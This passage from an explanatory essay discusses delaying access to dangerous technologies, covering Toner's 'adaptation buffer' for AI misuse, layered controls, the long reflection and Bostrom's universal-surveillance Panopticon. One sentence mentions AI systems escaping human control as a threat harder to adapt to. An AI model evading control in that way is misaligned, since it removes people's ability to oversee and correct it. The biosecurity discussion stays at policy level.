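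The number of people able to use a dangerous technique may also start small and then grow. Bostrom suggests that a dangerous biological technique might for several years be usable only by experts in one type of laboratory. During those years, careful screening of job applicants could meaningfully reduce the risk, and other people could prepare for when the technique becomes easy.

### What can delay buy?

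Denial that is certain to fail eventually can still be worthwhile if a defence is ready before it does. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes this case for dangerous uses of AI in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that AI could soon help terrorists and that even one attack could be catastrophic, but she rejects the conclusion that governments should try indefinitely to stop capable models from spreading.

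This is because policy can target either the frontier, meaning the most advanced AI systems at any given time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Few organisations can afford to build frontier systems, so controls on them are fairly practical. But once a developer has reached a fixed capability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

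Toner compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner calls the period between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Power companies could improve their computer security, and software firms could use the newest models to find weaknesses before criminals do. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses.

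Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting before they publish a model's weights, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparations start sooner. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

The value of a delay depends on whether the defence is ready when the delay ends. The table below assumes that a fully effective defence takes five years to build and that denial works perfectly until it collapses.

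| Delay | Years without protection | Total risk if the yearly risk is 63% | Total risk if the yearly risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 1 year | 4 | 98% | 19% |
| 3 years | 2 | 87% | 10% |
| 4 years | 1 | 63% | 5% |
| 5 years | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Each year of delay helps about equally if the yearly risk is low, but if the risk is high, the first year is almost no help and the last helps a great deal. A short delay is therefore easiest to justify when the risk is low or the defence is nearly finished. At AI's current pace of progress, even a fivefold advantage in computing power gains only about seven months, which is not long to rebuild a country's computer security.

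Toner admits that adaptation might fail. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. Bostrom adds that some dangers may never have a good defence, in which case delay only postpones the problem.

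Governments can also use the time to reach an agreement, but the nuclear precedent is discouraging. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom thinks a new danger might leave years, or only days, between the first clear warning and when controls have to work.

### Detours and layers

Someone who takes a substitute route usually needs more money, time and help, and each extra helper might talk. If every helper has a 10 per cent chance of alerting the authorities, a plot with five helpers stays secret 59 per cent of the time, and one with 20 helpers 12 per cent of the time.

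In the original example, the one-year risk falls from 24 to 19 per cent if the substitute route needs five helpers, and to 11 per cent if it needs 20. The risk can't fall below about 10 per cent, however many helpers the substitute route needs, because ten of the 100 defectors never had to take it. Investigators who watch for substitute routes therefore complement good controls on the main route but don't replace them. They also do less against a substitute that one person can use alone, such as a downloaded AI model.

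Several layers of control can in principle do far better than one. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. In the example with 100 defectors and no substitute route, the chance of a successful attempt over ten years would be about 1 per cent.

But the failures may have a common cause. A scientist at a respected laboratory might pass a DNA supplier's customer checks, already have the skills to make a virus, and have permission to keep live pathogens. None of the three layers would stop this person. If one defector in 20 is like this, about 5 per cent of attempts get through, 50 times as many as before, and the ten-year risk rises from 1 to 39 per cent. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each could still stop 90 per cent of attempts overall.

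A measure that works in a different way would add much more protection than a fourth check on the same credentials, which would add almost nothing. An insider who can deceive a DNA supplier may still have colleagues who notice something odd, and cannot affect whether hospitals have stockpiled masks. Toner's defensive measures are useful layers because they can limit the harm after every access control has failed.

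### A restraint that has to last

Some proposals would need denial to work for much longer than an adaptation buffer would. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what kind of future it wants before taking steps it can't undo. This period might last for centuries. Launching self-copying probes to other galaxies, for example, would have to wait until it was over.

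To keep the total chance of a defection below 10 per cent, the constant yearly risk must be no more than about 1 in 95 for a restraint lasting ten years, 1 in 950 for one lasting 100 years, and 1 in 9,500 for one lasting 1,000 years. With the 24 per cent yearly risk from the earlier example, somebody would probably break the restraint within three years.

A yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to 63 per cent over a century if it stays constant. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the total never exceeds about 14 per cent, however long the reflection lasts. A long restraint is therefore plausible only if people keep making defection harder or less attractive. Ord accounts for this by having humanity reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level before it begins to reflect.

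Enforcement can reduce the risk, but motives matter too. A group has a fairly good lawful alternative to defecting if it expects a fair share of whatever follows the reflection, but not if it expects to lose the debate. Some people will reject the whole idea, as some chemists reject the warnings about mirror life, and they may see no reason to wait for a consensus they never wanted.

The reflection could continue after some defections. Others could still recall or overtake a slow probe, and a small settlement on another planet would leave most questions about the future open. Restraint needs to be strictest for acts that spread by themselves or let one group overpower all the others.

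Stopping all new technology to guard against every possible defection would be self-defeating. Bostrom says a complete halt would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. A long reflection would need to forbid a few irreversible acts while allowing science to continue, even though science may make those acts easier.

### What would near-complete denial cost everyone else?

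Bostrom describes what it might take to stop individuals from using a weapon of mass destruction that is very easy to make. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

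The harm to innocent people would outweigh the expense. If the software wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of people, it would put about 80 million innocent people under suspicion. If the apocalyptic residual is one person in a million, or 8,000 people, that is 10,000 innocent people for each member of the residual. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support jailing 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter.

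A worldwide disaster could start in one country that refused to join, so Bostrom thinks the most dangerous technologies would also require strong global governance. A system switched on only in an emergency would be less oppressive from day to day. But governments would have to build it beforehand, and a later ruler could misuse it.

Bostrom doesn't say whether the protection would be worth these dangers. Surveillance could help dictators prevent rebellion and make everyone else more guarded and conventional. A world government taken over by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. These dangers are especially serious for the long reflection, which the measures are supposed to protect, because people who are afraid to voice unpopular ideas can't reflect very well.

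Invented figures show how concentrated power could offset most of the benefit of surveillance. If near-complete surveillance cuts the risk of devastation over a century from 20 to 2 per cent but creates a 15 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, the chance of one disaster or the other is still about 17 per cent. Whether to accept that trade-off depends on how bad the tyranny would be compared with the devastation, and on two probabilities that nobody can measure.

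Criminologists have debated milder versions of these objections for decades. *Ethical and Social Perspectives on Situational Crime Prevention* (2000), edited by Andrew von Hirsch, David Garland and Alison Wakefield, appeared when most discussion was still about whether the approach worked. The collection examines whether situational measures restrict people's movements too much or subject their everyday lives to intrusive scrutiny, and whether ethical principles could separate acceptable measures from unacceptable ones.

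Clarke had already answered some of these worries in 1997. Critics feared a "fortress society" of people barricaded in their homes, or a state that watched everyone. Clarke replied that many measures are barely noticeable, and that some, such as street lighting, make people less afraid. He added that citizens of a democracy would resist surveillance that threatened their liberties. Situational prevention also requires measures tailored to particular problems, often by private organisations, so blanket state control would contradict its basic method. If people object to one measure, they can often choose another.

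These replies work well for car locks and street lights, but not for a universal system of surveillance. That system would apply to everyone by design, the state would run it, and a country that voted to leave it would endanger all the others. The case for it also depends on there being no milder alternative. Someone can consistently accept nearly everything Clarke defended and still reject the Panopticon.

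Farrell and Tilley (2020), in *Elegant security*, offer a more useful way to tell good measures from bad ones. They argue that critics often treat all security alike, even though some measures, such as a car fuel cap that opens only from the inside, threaten nobody's civil liberties. They say the best security is on by default, inoffensive to look at, powerful, ethically acceptable, effortless and worth its cost. A DNA synthesiser that automatically checks each job against a list of dangerous sequences could meet most of these conditions. Making everyone wear a camera around their neck would clearly fail the ethical one, regardless of its effect on safety.

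Restricting access also means excluding people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. *Crime Prevention by Exclusion* (Holmen, Petersen and Ryberg, 2025) collects work on whether exclusion can be discriminatory or fail to respect potential offenders as rational agents. A locked laboratory door is fairly easy to defend against the second objection, since it stops everyone without a key. It is harder to defend a rule that bars a qualified biologist because of nationality or a statistical prediction, when that biologist has never chosen to do harm.

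In *Ethics and Situational Crime Prevention*, Petersen argues that even a measure that prevents crime can be wrong if it harms more people than it helps or violates their right to move freely. Petersen also examines whether gated communities displace crime and leave people unequally protected. Unequal protection is less of a concern when a danger would devastate the whole world, because a rich country can't push the disaster onto a poor one. The burdens of prevention can still be very unequal. A large company can afford licences and inspections that would close a small laboratory, and students in countries under export controls may lose access to equipment that students elsewhere use freely.

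People could also die because of the lost research. The DNA, computing power and laboratory skills that might help an attacker also help people who develop vaccines and other defences. If controls slow attackers and defenders equally, they lengthen the adaptation buffer, but nobody is better prepared when it ends. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, instead of slowing everything.

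Bostrom's narrower suggestions for biology would be much easier to live with than universal surveillance. They include background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and DNA synthesis provided by a few closely monitored companies, so that fewer people need their own machine. Bostrom presents these as partial protection against a limited set of dangers. They would do little to stop a weapon that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery.
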